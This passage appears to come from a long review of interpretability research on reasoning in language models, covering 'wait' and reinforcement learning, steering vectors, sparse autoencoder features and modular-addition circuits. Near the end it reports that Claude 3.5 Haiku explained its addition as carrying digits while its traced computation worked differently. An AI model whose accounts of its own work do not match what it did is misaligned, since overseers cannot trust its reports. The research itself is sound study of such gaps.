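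"Wait" may have disappeared because about half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and earned no reward. But the word disappeared again when the team repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. In a matching run, the sample sentences opened with "Next" instead of "Wait". Final accuracy was 66.6 per cent with "Next" and 68.2 per cent with "Wait", so planting "Wait" brought little if any benefit.

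This result may be compatible with the Countdown experiments, in which planted behaviours helped greatly. Countdown samples with backtracking show a model how to abandon one attempt and try another, whereas changing "Next" to "Wait" at the start of a sentence leaves the mathematics unchanged. The models and tasks also differ, so a direct comparison would require training the same model on each kind of sample.

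### Testing whether "wait" follows a mistake

A model can write "wait" more often without using it more meaningfully. To test for this, Kou and colleagues took the opening steps of correct solutions and made a copy of each with one arithmetic error added. They had a model continue both versions, and a program recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences.

A good error signal should appear often after a mistake (a hit) and rarely after correct work (a false alarm). Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure called d′, pronounced "d prime":

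d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It turns 50 per cent into 0 and 84 per cent into about 1. If a model writes "wait" equally often with and without an error, d′ is 0.

| OLMo-3 | Before zero-RL | After zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after an error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after correct steps | 19.9% | 25.4% |
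| d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |

After zero-RL, "wait" distinguished errors from correct work better than before, although Kou and colleagues had predicted that frequent use would make it less informative. The trained model also wrote "wait" more readily when nothing was wrong. If one step in ten contained an error, only about 24 per cent of the trained model's uses of "wait" would follow a real error, compared with 21 per cent for the base model. A reader who took each "wait" to mean that the model had found a mistake would usually be wrong about either model.

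The higher d′ is some evidence that reinforcement learning improved the behaviour behind the word, or at least tied the word more closely to it. The result comes from one training run, and the test used only added arithmetic errors. It also did not recur in a larger OLMo model that was fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, where d′ for all words and phrases of this kind fell from 0.97 to 0.86.

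### A judge that reversed the trend

Counting a word is at least objective. Many studies instead ask a language model to judge whether a sentence revises an earlier step, which can give a false account of how a model's reasoning changed during training. Kou and colleagues had a panel of ten people with PhD-level training and two language models label the same 60 sentences, which OLMo-3 produced either before zero-RL or late in it.

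| Labeller | Revisions before zero-RL | Revisions late in zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

These percentages are weighted to represent all the sentences the models wrote. Revision became more common according to the human labels but halved according to Qwen2.5-7B, because it marked many revisions in the base model's text that people did not. Its moderate overall agreement with people (Cohen's kappa of 0.64) did not guarantee the right trend. The sample is small, and the uncertainty range for the 15.9 per cent runs from 4.4 to 36.0.

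A similar mistake could affect other studies that compare a model before and after training. Gandhi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, though there is no evidence that it made the same mistake. Such a mistake would not affect the main Countdown results, because a program can check whether an answer reaches the target, but it could affect the claims about which behaviours grew or shrank.

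### The word and the behaviour have different origins

Kou and colleagues note that they traced the word "wait", not reflection itself. Searching only for that word would miss signs of reflection in the Qwen2.5 base models, which almost never write it. Liu and colleagues found these models writing "double-check" and "re-evaluate", and Gandhi and colleagues found verification and backtracking in the 3-billion-parameter version before any reinforcement learning.

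The panel judged 15 of 27 uses of "wait" from OLMo-3's mid-training stage to be reflective, compared with only 2 of 27 from the main pretraining stage. Mid-training therefore seems to have introduced a new use of the word as well as making it more frequent, but nearly half of the mid-training uses in the sample still did not signal reflection.

The evidence mostly suggests that models pick up the word "wait" from training text. It is harder to establish where checking and backtracking come from, because they can take many forms, including the silent trial and error that Qwen adopted in Countdown. A convincing study would need to test for the behaviour directly at each stage of training, for example by adding an error and seeing whether the model corrects it, whatever words it uses.

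### Selecting old abilities or building new ones

These findings are part of a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new reasoning abilities. One side holds that it mainly makes the model better at using abilities it already has. Kou and colleagues cite several papers for this view, including one by Yue and colleagues (2025), who ask in their title whether such training takes a model beyond its base version.

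The model learns from its own attempts, so training can reward a method only if the model sometimes tries it and succeeds. The base models that Liu and colleagues tested could all solve some problems when given eight attempts at each. They also trained a small Qwen model only on grade-school problems, and its accuracy on much harder tests nearly doubled. They conclude that training reinforced correct reasoning the model already had, since easy problems could not have taught it the harder mathematics.

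Giving the base model many attempts is a natural way to test this view. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A base model that solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts has a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Training might raise its success rate on the first attempt to 90 per cent, which would look like a new ability even though the model had only become more reliable. Stronger evidence of a new ability would be a problem that the trained model solves regularly and the base model never solves in thousands of attempts. Even this test is imperfect because a model can guess the answer. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has about a 63 per cent chance of finding it at least once in 1,000 attempts, so researchers also need to check the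 reasoning.

The other side emphasises how much changes during training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest level of MATH problems rose from about 55 to 90 per cent, and DeepSeek says the model developed its strategies by itself. But Guo and colleagues also write that base models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks" and that reinforcement learning unlocks it, so the two sides partly agree.

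Some of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Suppose a solution needs five steps, and a base model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It will complete the solution once in 100,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90 per cent, the model will complete the solution 59 per cent of the time. This can be called selection, because training has only strengthened steps the model could already take, or invention, because the base model would almost never write those steps together.

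The exception among the 18 zero-RL runs is a real example of this difficulty. General-Reasoner, trained from the base model Qwen3-4B, came to write sentences such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." The base model used "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. The trained model used it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, which would be about 126 uses in the same amount of text, though some other samples gave roughly half that rate.

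Neither the base model nor the training method alone seems to explain the exception. With the same method, the larger Qwen3-14B used "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens, just below the threshold. When Kou and colleagues applied their own method to Qwen3-4B, the rate rose briefly to 0.08 and then fell to 0.03. They suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, because its developers had used more reasoning and synthetic text late in pretraining, but nobody outside the company knows whether that text included worked solutions containing "wait".

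For checking and backtracking in small and medium-sized models, the evidence currently favours selection. These behaviours already appear in base models, adding them beforehand improves later learning, and training strengthens or removes them depending on what is rewarded. Selection can still involve improvement, as the rise in d′ shows that OLMo-3's "wait" indicated errors more reliably after training than before.

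Much larger models could be different. The runs that Kou and colleagues counted used models with at most 32 billion parameters, whereas R1-Zero has 671 billion. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes zero-RL on a trillion-parameter model, Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, and calls the result "emergent reasoning from scratch". Here, "from scratch" means without worked examples of reasoning; the model is still pretrained. *Ring-Zero* gives the richer knowledge and latent abilities of larger base models as a reason to train at this scale. To tell whether a strategy in such a model is new, researchers would need a very large sample of its base model's output. A habit that occurs once in half a million tokens is easy to miss but, as General-Reasoner suggests, may be enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

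## Finding and steering reasoning behaviours inside language models

The word "wait" is not a reliable sign that a language model is backtracking, since the model can write it and continue as before, or change course without it. Several groups have therefore looked for backtracking and similar behaviours in the activations of reasoning models as well as in their text. They mostly use steering, which means adding a direction to the activations and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. If the model backtracks more often, the direction has some influence on backtracking. It is harder to show that the direction represents backtracking itself and not the words that usually come with it.

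### Computing a direction for backtracking

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, studied three small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's reasoning. The models reasoned about 500 tasks, and GPT-4o labelled each passage as one of six behaviours, such as deduction, testing an example or backtracking.

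The steering direction is the difference between two averages:

v = (average activations in backtracking passages) − (average activations in all responses).

Suppose a layer had only two activations. In backtracking passages they averaged 3 and 1, and overall they averaged 1 and 1. The direction v would be (2, 0), so adding it would raise the first activation and leave the second unchanged. Because the formula compares averages, v includes everything that backtracking passages have in common. If most of them start with "wait", v will partly reflect that word.

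Every layer has its own version of v. To choose one, the researchers estimated how much adding each would change the model's prediction of the next token. In the Llama model, they chose layer 12 of 32. They avoided the earliest layers, where the directions closely resembled the model's representations of particular words.

On 50 new tasks, adding the direction increased the share of text that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking, and subtracting it reduced that share. Directions for expressing uncertainty and for testing examples had the same effects on those behaviours.

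These results depend on GPT-4o's labels, which Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge were sometimes wrong. In their published example, the labelled version of a response contains several sentences that are missing from the original. Either the example is mixed up or GPT-4o rewrote text that it was only supposed to label.

### Steering with a direction from the base model

A distilled model starts out as an ordinary language model, so researchers can look for the same direction in that original model. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, did this for the base model Llama-3.1-8B and the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1. They ran the distilled model's responses through both models and computed a backtracking direction from each, using tokens about 8 to 13 places before the backtracking passages, usually near the start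 of the previous sentence. At that point the model has not yet written "wait", so the direction is less likely to just reflect that word.

Steering the distilled model with a direction found in the base model made it backtrack much more, about as well as steering it with its own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones in a space this large score close to 0. Some similarity is unsurprising, because the distilled model started from the base model's weights and both directions came from the same text. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that fine-tuning later connected to backtracking. They do not know what it is, but it might, for example, be a sign that the last step was doubtful.

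The direction had a much larger effect than random noise or directions for other behaviours, such as deduction. But noise also made the model write "wait" more often, so part of any steering effect may come from disturbing the model. The researchers also checked whether the base model's direction simply raised the scores of "wait" and "but" as next words, and it did not.

The evidence has two main weaknesses. First, the steering tests measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", so a base model that backtracked in other words would have scored zero. Second, the direction is active throughout much of the distilled model's reasoning, including some places where the model isn't backtracking. The model also sometimes backtracks when the direction is absent, so the direction is at best one part of the mechanism for backtracking in one model.

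### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

If a base model already has much of what it needs for backtracking, later training might mainly teach it when to backtrack. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this idea by trying to reproduce a reasoning model's performance with its base model. Their hybrid model works as follows:

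1. A small sparse autoencoder sorts sentences from the reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result.
2. For each category, training finds a direction that makes the base model's next token more like the reasoning model's.
3. To solve a new problem, both models read the same text. While they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it.
4. When they disagree, the sparse autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning model's activations. The program adds that category's direction to the base model, which then chooses the token. A small extra network sets the strength.

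The base model therefore writes all the text, while the reasoning model determines when to steer and towards what kind of step. The researchers measured success as

gap closed = (hybrid score − base score) / (reasoning model's score − base score).

On a set of grade-school problems, for example, one base model scored 71.5 per cent, the hybrid 90.7 and the reasoning model 93.4, so the hybrid closed about 88 per cent of the gap between the other two.

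The study covers nine pairs of models and three sets of mathematics problems. For the four reasoning models trained only by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed 76 per cent of the gap on average while steering about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. The paper reports an average of 11 per cent for distilled models, but its detailed results match that number only if they include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The four purely distilled models average about 8.5 per cent.

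The fairest comparison is between three reasoning models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B. These are their results on MATH-500:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base score | Hybrid score | Reasoning model's score | Gap closed | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% | 23.4% |
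| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% | 22.7% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, whereas distillation also teaches it new ones. This agrees with the finding that zero-RL rarely introduced the word "wait", while fine-tuning on worked reasoning nearly always did. It may also help explain why the hybrid closed essentially none of the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, even though the base model contains a direction that can trigger backtracking in the distilled one. However, the researchers acknowledge that their method may simply be worse at finding the right directions for distilled models.

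### How much of the skill is in the timing

The average of 76 per cent combines very different results for small and large models. On the two sets of competition problems, the hybrid closed 83 to 107 per cent of the gap for the two smallest models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 49 to 60 per cent for the two largest. About half of the larger models' gains on these problems therefore remains unexplained.

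The researchers tested the parts of the hybrid separately on two of the pairs, where the full version closed about 77 per cent of the gap on two sets of problems:

| Change to the hybrid | Gap closed, 1.5-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|
| Random category at each steered token | 20–28% |
| Random directions of the same size | −28% and −13% |
| Steering at random positions | −8% and 28% |

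A negative figure means the hybrid did worse than the base model. The directions, the choice of category and the timing all matter, although the larger model still improved somewhat with badly timed steering.

Venhoff and colleagues also argue that so few interventions could not carry enough information to pass on the answers. This argument is weak because, if the program steers 24 tokens of a 400-token solution and chooses among 15 categories each time, the choices could carry up to 24 × log₂ 15, or about 94 bits, while an answer between 0 and 999 needs only 10. A better reason to doubt such leakage is that the researchers trained the sparse autoencoder only to reproduce activations, and nothing in that training favoured developing a code for answers.

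More seriously, knowing when to backtrack can require much of the skill. A chess player whose coach tapped the table whenever a winning sacrifice was available would find many more sacrifices, but the coach would be supplying part of the skill. Similarly, the reasoning model in the hybrid reads every line and may have detected a mistake before it triggers a check. The experiment shows that the base model can carry out many of the steps when prompted at the right moment, but it does not show that learning to recognise that moment is a minor addition.

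### Finding behaviours without labels

To find its categories, the hybrid used a sparse autoencoder, which does not need a list of behaviours in advance. A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's activations x into a list of feature strengths z, then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

z = ReLU(Ex + b) and x̂ = Dz + c.

E and D are grids of weights, b and c are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

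|x − x̂|² + λ × (a penalty on z).

The first part rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero, and λ sets its weight. The penalty can be the number of active features or the sum of their strengths. Another version, which the hybrid used, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the others to zero. Each column of D is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction, so researchers can also use it for steering.

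Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, applied this idea in a method called RISE. They gave a small R1-distilled Qwen model 500 mathematics problems, split its reasoning into short steps and recorded the activations at the end of each step. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on these activations.

Labels came in only afterwards. GPT-5 classified each step as reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking or something else, and the researchers looked for features that were most active in each group. They averaged the features specific to reflection into one direction w of length 1, and steered with

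h′ = h + αw(w · h),

where w · h measures how much of that direction the activations h already contain. Setting α to −1 removes it completely, and positive values amplify it. On a set of 30 competition problems, the count of reflection steps changed as follows:

| α | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection steps | 58.6 | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 | 166.9 |

The same direction also changed the amount of reflection on science and logic questions, although the sparse autoencoder had learned only from mathematics.

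Zhang and colleagues found another direction without labelling any behaviour, by searching for "confidence" features, which made the model more certain of its next token. Steering with these features cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3 to 20.0 per cent, a difference of one problem out of 30. Much of this model's reflection may therefore have contributed little, though the sample is too small to be sure.

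These experiments steer the model's final layer, which is a weakness because a direction there can affect the next word almost immediately. Steering with the confidence features led to fewer steps beginning with "Wait" or "Alternatively". It may have suppressed reflection, or it may have made these opening words less likely, with the rest of the step following from whatever the model wrote instead. Checking which words the directions make more or less likely, as Ward and colleagues did, would help to show which happened.

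### Features that respond to words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this worry in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. They count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it is more active on reasoning than on other text, stays inactive when typical reasoning words appear in text without reasoning, and stays active when someone rewords the reasoning but keeps its logic.

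The researchers tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, using six open models. For each, they took the 100 features that best distinguished written reasoning from ordinary web text. They then picked a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activated each feature and inserted them into web text. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became noticeably more active.

That range includes small effects, and the researchers counted each feature's strongest response across several ways of inserting words. When only large effects are counted (a Cohen's d of at least 0.8), the share in their main results ranges from 23 to 66 per cent. Even so, many features that seem to detect reasoning respond strongly to a few words.

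Google's Gemini 3 Pro ran a harder test on the features that did not respond. It guessed what each one detected, then tried to prove that the feature did not detect reasoning. It wrote passages that contained no reasoning but were meant to activate the feature, and reworded passages of reasoning so that the feature would not activate. None of the 248 features in this test qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

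Ma and colleagues also explain why sparse autoencoders might favour such phrases. Suppose activations during reasoning have two parts of equal size. One is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always lies along a single direction with strength 1. The other is the reasoning itself, which varies so much between problems that it spreads over 100 directions, with a strength of 0.1 in each. When the penalty is the sum of the strengths, the best solution subtracts a fixed amount from each strength and sets any negative result to zero. If that amount is 0.2, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, while all 100 reasoning directions fall to zero.

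This is a simplified model, and the researchers present it only to motivate their tests. The tests may also be too strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a feature that detected only one kind of reasoning, such as checking a sum, could fail a test for reasoning in general. Running the same procedure on a feature whose meaning is well established would help show whether any feature can pass.

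Ma and colleagues point out that the result also provides little evidence about reasoning spread across many features. It does not directly contradict RISE, because RISE compares reflection with other reasoning steps, not with web pages. But it does show that a difference in a feature's activity between two kinds of text is not enough to justify calling the feature "reflection".

### Carrying a strategy to another problem

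A strategy should apply to many problems, so a hidden representation of one should too. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, tried to build this requirement into their test. They split a language model's behaviour into two stages, choosing a strategy and then carrying it out:

p(y | x) = ∫ r(z | x) g(y | x, z) dz.

Here x is the problem, y is the written solution and z is a short list of numbers meant to represent the strategy. The function r gives the probability of each z for the problem, and g writes a solution using the chosen z. The integral sums over all possible values of z, so the two stages together should produce the same mix of solutions as the original model.

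Ordinary training fails because the original model can already write good solutions without z, so the second stage can ignore z and still match it perfectly. Altabaa and Lafferty therefore made predictions depend more on z for tokens that the original model was unsure about, since strategies often diverge there. For example, one can begin solving 3x + 6 = 15 by subtracting 6 or by dividing by 3. The first token that reveals this choice is hard to predict, but much of what follows is routine.

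The researchers tried this on six families of tasks, including sorting, adding numbers and solving equations, in which a program can identify the strategy from the solution. They took a value of z from one problem, reused it on another from the same family and checked whether both solutions used the same strategy. With ordinary training, z had little connection to strategy, but with their method the same z tended to produce the same strategy on different problems. This consistency weakened when they reversed the weighting so that z had to account for predictable tokens instead.

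The test is stricter than checking whether a feature is active in the right sentences. But the researchers had first trained the models on artificial solutions that used known strategies, so they knew there was something to find. The same value of z could also represent one strategy for sorting and an unrelated one for equations. It is not yet clear whether the method would find strategies such as working backwards in ordinary mathematical reasoning.

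### A readable concept that does not change the move

Altabaa and Lafferty also found that a linear probe could often read the strategy from the original model's activations before they added z. But as with the chess and Hex networks, reading a concept from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, found a clear example of this in language models that learned tic-tac-toe by reinforcement learning. After training, their best model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen, chose a best move in 74 per cent of test positions.

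A probe in the middle of this network identified whose turn it was perfectly, both before and after training. It was much worse at identifying the strategic situation, such as having to block a threat. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score was 0.686 before training and 0.684 afterwards, even though the model's play had improved greatly.

The researchers then used activation patching on 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves. They counted how often the model, given one board, chose the best move for the other.

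| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 10 of 100 moves matched the other board |
| Patching layer 25 of 28 from the other board | 66 of 100 matched |
| Patching layer 25 from an unrelated board | 12 of 100 matched |
| Patching layer 13, 17 or 21 from the other board | Moves unchanged |
| Steering along the middle layer's "whose turn" direction | Moves unchanged |

Random directions of the same size did disrupt the moves, so the steering was strong enough to have an effect. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model does not compute its move from the readable turn direction, and that the move is decided in the late layers.

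The second conclusion calls for some caution. Layer 25 is so close to the output that the model may already have chosen its move by then, in which case the patch copies the choice without showing how the model made it. The null result for steering is also inconclusive, because later layers could reread whose turn it is from the prompt. The activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model wrote any reasoning, so they would not reveal a strategy that it worked out in its chain of thought.

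The model's behaviour also gives reason to doubt that it had learned a general strategy. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 44 per cent when the researchers drew the board with text characters instead of describing it in words. When they rotated or reflected a board, it chose the corresponding move only a little more than half the time.

### Controls for a claimed strategy feature

Together, these studies suggest six controls for anyone who claims that a feature or direction represents a strategy:

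1. Steer with random directions of the same size, and with directions for other behaviours. Both should have much less effect.
2. Put the feature's favourite words into text without reasoning, and reword real reasoning without those words. The feature should follow the reasoning.
3. Remove the feature as well as adding it. Adding it shows only that it can trigger the behaviour, whereas removing it tests whether the model normally depends on it.
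4. Measure the behaviour without counting words. For backtracking, one could plant arithmetic errors, as Kou and colleagues did, and count corrections instead of words.
5. Try the feature on new kinds of problem, and retrain the sparse autoencoder from different random weights to see whether the feature returns. In one test of the hybrid's small sparse autoencoders, about 93 per cent of features matched between runs.
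6. Check for side effects, and compare them with those of removing equally active features that have nothing to do with the strategy.

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, show why side effects and word counts matter. They suppressed each of the three most active features in an R1-distilled Qwen model while it wrote its chain of thought. Each time, the model used much less mathematical notation and almost never put its final answer in the required box. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting share the same features. But suppressing any very active feature might damage the output in this way, and only a comparison with other active features could rule that out.

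Suppressing one of the three also made the model's responses highly repetitive and more than five times their usual length. The model used about 34 more words and phrases such as "wait" and "let me" per 1,000 tokens, so counting those words alone would have made it seem more reflective.

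## When the human description does not match the computation

Controls like these can show that part of a network affects a behaviour, but they don't settle how to describe what that part does, because different methods can produce the same behaviour. Arithmetic makes this problem easy to study because researchers know every correct answer and can calculate the intermediate results each possible method would produce.

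### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap round at a fixed value p, as hours do on a clock. With p = 12, 8 + 6 is 2, because six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. People usually add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total is 12 or more, but a network that always gives the right answer may use a different method.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised those pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also began to answer nearly all the others correctly. By then it was turning the numbers into angles and adding the angles.

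The network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. It combines two numbers using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

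On a clock face with k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. By the identities, the sum has a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which puts it at 60°, the position of 2. The answer 2 therefore scores 1, while the answers 1 and 3 each score 0.87 and the answer 8 scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle and k = 1, the correct answer would score 1 and the answers on either side of it 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network avoids this by adding the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

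When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the others slightly improved performance. A network that added the two numbers and subtracted 113 would not depend on five particular frequencies, so these results are strong evidence against the everyday description.

### Two methods with the same answers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the "clock" and described another, the "pizza", that also starts by placing numbers on circles. The clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying sines and cosines. The pizza instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint of 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1. Both midpoints are on the line through 1 and 7, as is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to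 2 on the clock. Each answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

The two methods give answer c these scores:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.87 for 8 and 6, 0.5 for 11 and 3, and 0 for 10 and 4, which are opposite each other. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, which is on every line, so a pizza with one circle cannot solve 10 + 4, whereas the clock solves it as easily as any other sum. Networks can avoid this problem by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite.

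Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart in two networks trained with p = 59. One had ordinary attention, which lets a network adjust how much information it takes from each input. In the other, they fixed the attention to be the same for every input.

| Test | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| How little the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
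| How similarly the output responds to small changes in either input | 33% | 99% |
| Accuracy when the network keeps only three circles | 100% | 91.4% |

The results fit the clock method for the network with ordinary attention and the pizza method for the one with fixed attention. With all but one circle removed, the fixed-attention network's accuracy was 32.8 per cent overall and fell to zero for inputs certain distances apart, as expected from the pizza method.

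A formula's fit to the scores is less helpful. On single circles of the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in scores, but the clock formula explained about 75 per cent. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that when one of the formulas generates the scores exactly, the other explains 81 per cent of the variation. A researcher who tried only one formula could therefore easily accept the wrong one.

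Many networks fit neither description. Among the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, only about 34 per cent arranged the numbers in clear circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves.

### A dispute about the clock

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the two designs learn nearly the same method. They trained hundreds of networks and studied neurons in groups instead of one at a time. Just after the attention step, networks of both designs arranged pairs of inputs in a flat disc, as the pizza does with its midpoints. The researchers found the same disc in the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of a clock. They conclude that the clock, as first described, does not arise naturally in practice.

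Their own results suggest some differences remain. Making small changes to the inputs still gave clearly different results for the two designs on average, although this test could not classify every network. With ordinary attention, a few early neurons also responded to the sum of the inputs, as the clock would require.

The disagreement is partly about which part of the network the names "clock" and "pizza" should describe. Zhong and colleagues rely mainly on the pattern in the final scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues focus on an early layer. A network could resemble the pizza in an early layer and still produce final scores more like the clock's.

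*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a broader description that covers both methods. In one pizza network, neurons that respond strongly to a number also respond to numbers about four places away. A group of such neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and combining groups with different spacings leaves only one. This resembles using the Chinese remainder theorem to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. The clock and pizza descriptions are more specific than this one but compatible with it.

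A description can also be correct about what part of a network does without explaining how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues tried every input to establish what one layer of the pizza network outputs, but did not explain how the layer computes it.

Networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies at once, which made their method look much harder to understand than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to researchers analysing the networks with a mathematical tool designed for addition. With a tool designed for multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out, and the networks turn out to multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is equivalent to 3² and 6 to 3³, so 2 × 6 is equivalent to 3⁵, which is equivalent to 5.

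### Months that turn into numbers

Language models also represent some concepts in circles. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for the twelve months form one. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that, to work out the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. This is closer to what a person might do than the method the circle might suggest, which is to move halfway round it.

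Both methods lead to February, but they differ partway through. On a circle of months, totals of 3 and 15 are the same point, March, but in ordinary addition they are different numbers. The researchers therefore took activations from month questions and patched them into plain sums. If these activations held only a position on the circle, totals of 3 and 15 should have had the same effect. Instead, they made the model output different numbers. The output was never a month, and in more than 60 per cent of cases it was the total that ordinary addition predicts, or that total plus 100.

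When the model got a month question wrong, such as 20 months after October, patching still produced the correct total in 63 per cent of cases. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total to a month.

The human description still only partly fits, because the model doesn't add 8 and 6 the way people learn to at school. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that help to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. These neurons form groups that track the total on circles that repeat at different intervals, such as every 2, 5 or 10. On the circle that repeats every 10, 14 is in the same place as 4, which gives the last digit. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses this case to argue that a phrase like "the addition circuit" makes several interacting mechanisms sound like one. Even these circles may not be the whole explanation, because the researchers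 had to enlarge them to ten times their normal size to steer the model's answers.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared the method a model used with the method it said it used. They studied Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. They built a more readable approximation of the model from sparse features, then traced how those features affected each other.

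Two paths ran in parallel. One estimated that the total was near 92. The other computed the last digit of the total, 5, from the last digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. They traced the answer again with this question in the prompt and found the same two paths. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. The human account was partly right, because the model, like many people, had memorised the sums of single digits.

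The team also changed the last-digit path in a less obvious addition problem. The model was completing a reference to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of publication was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the team replaced the feature for "6 + 9" with one for "9 + 9", the model predicted 1998.

This confirms that the last-digit path affects the answer, but it doesn't rule out carrying, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1. A better test would replace "6 + 9" with "2 + 3", whose sum also ends in 5 but carries nothing. The model's answer to 36 + 59 should then fall to 85 if it carries, or stay at 95 if it combines an estimate with a last digit.

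Lindsey and colleagues say that the tracing method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The result about addition also applies only to sums that the model answers immediately, and a model that writes out a column addition may carry digits as it describes.

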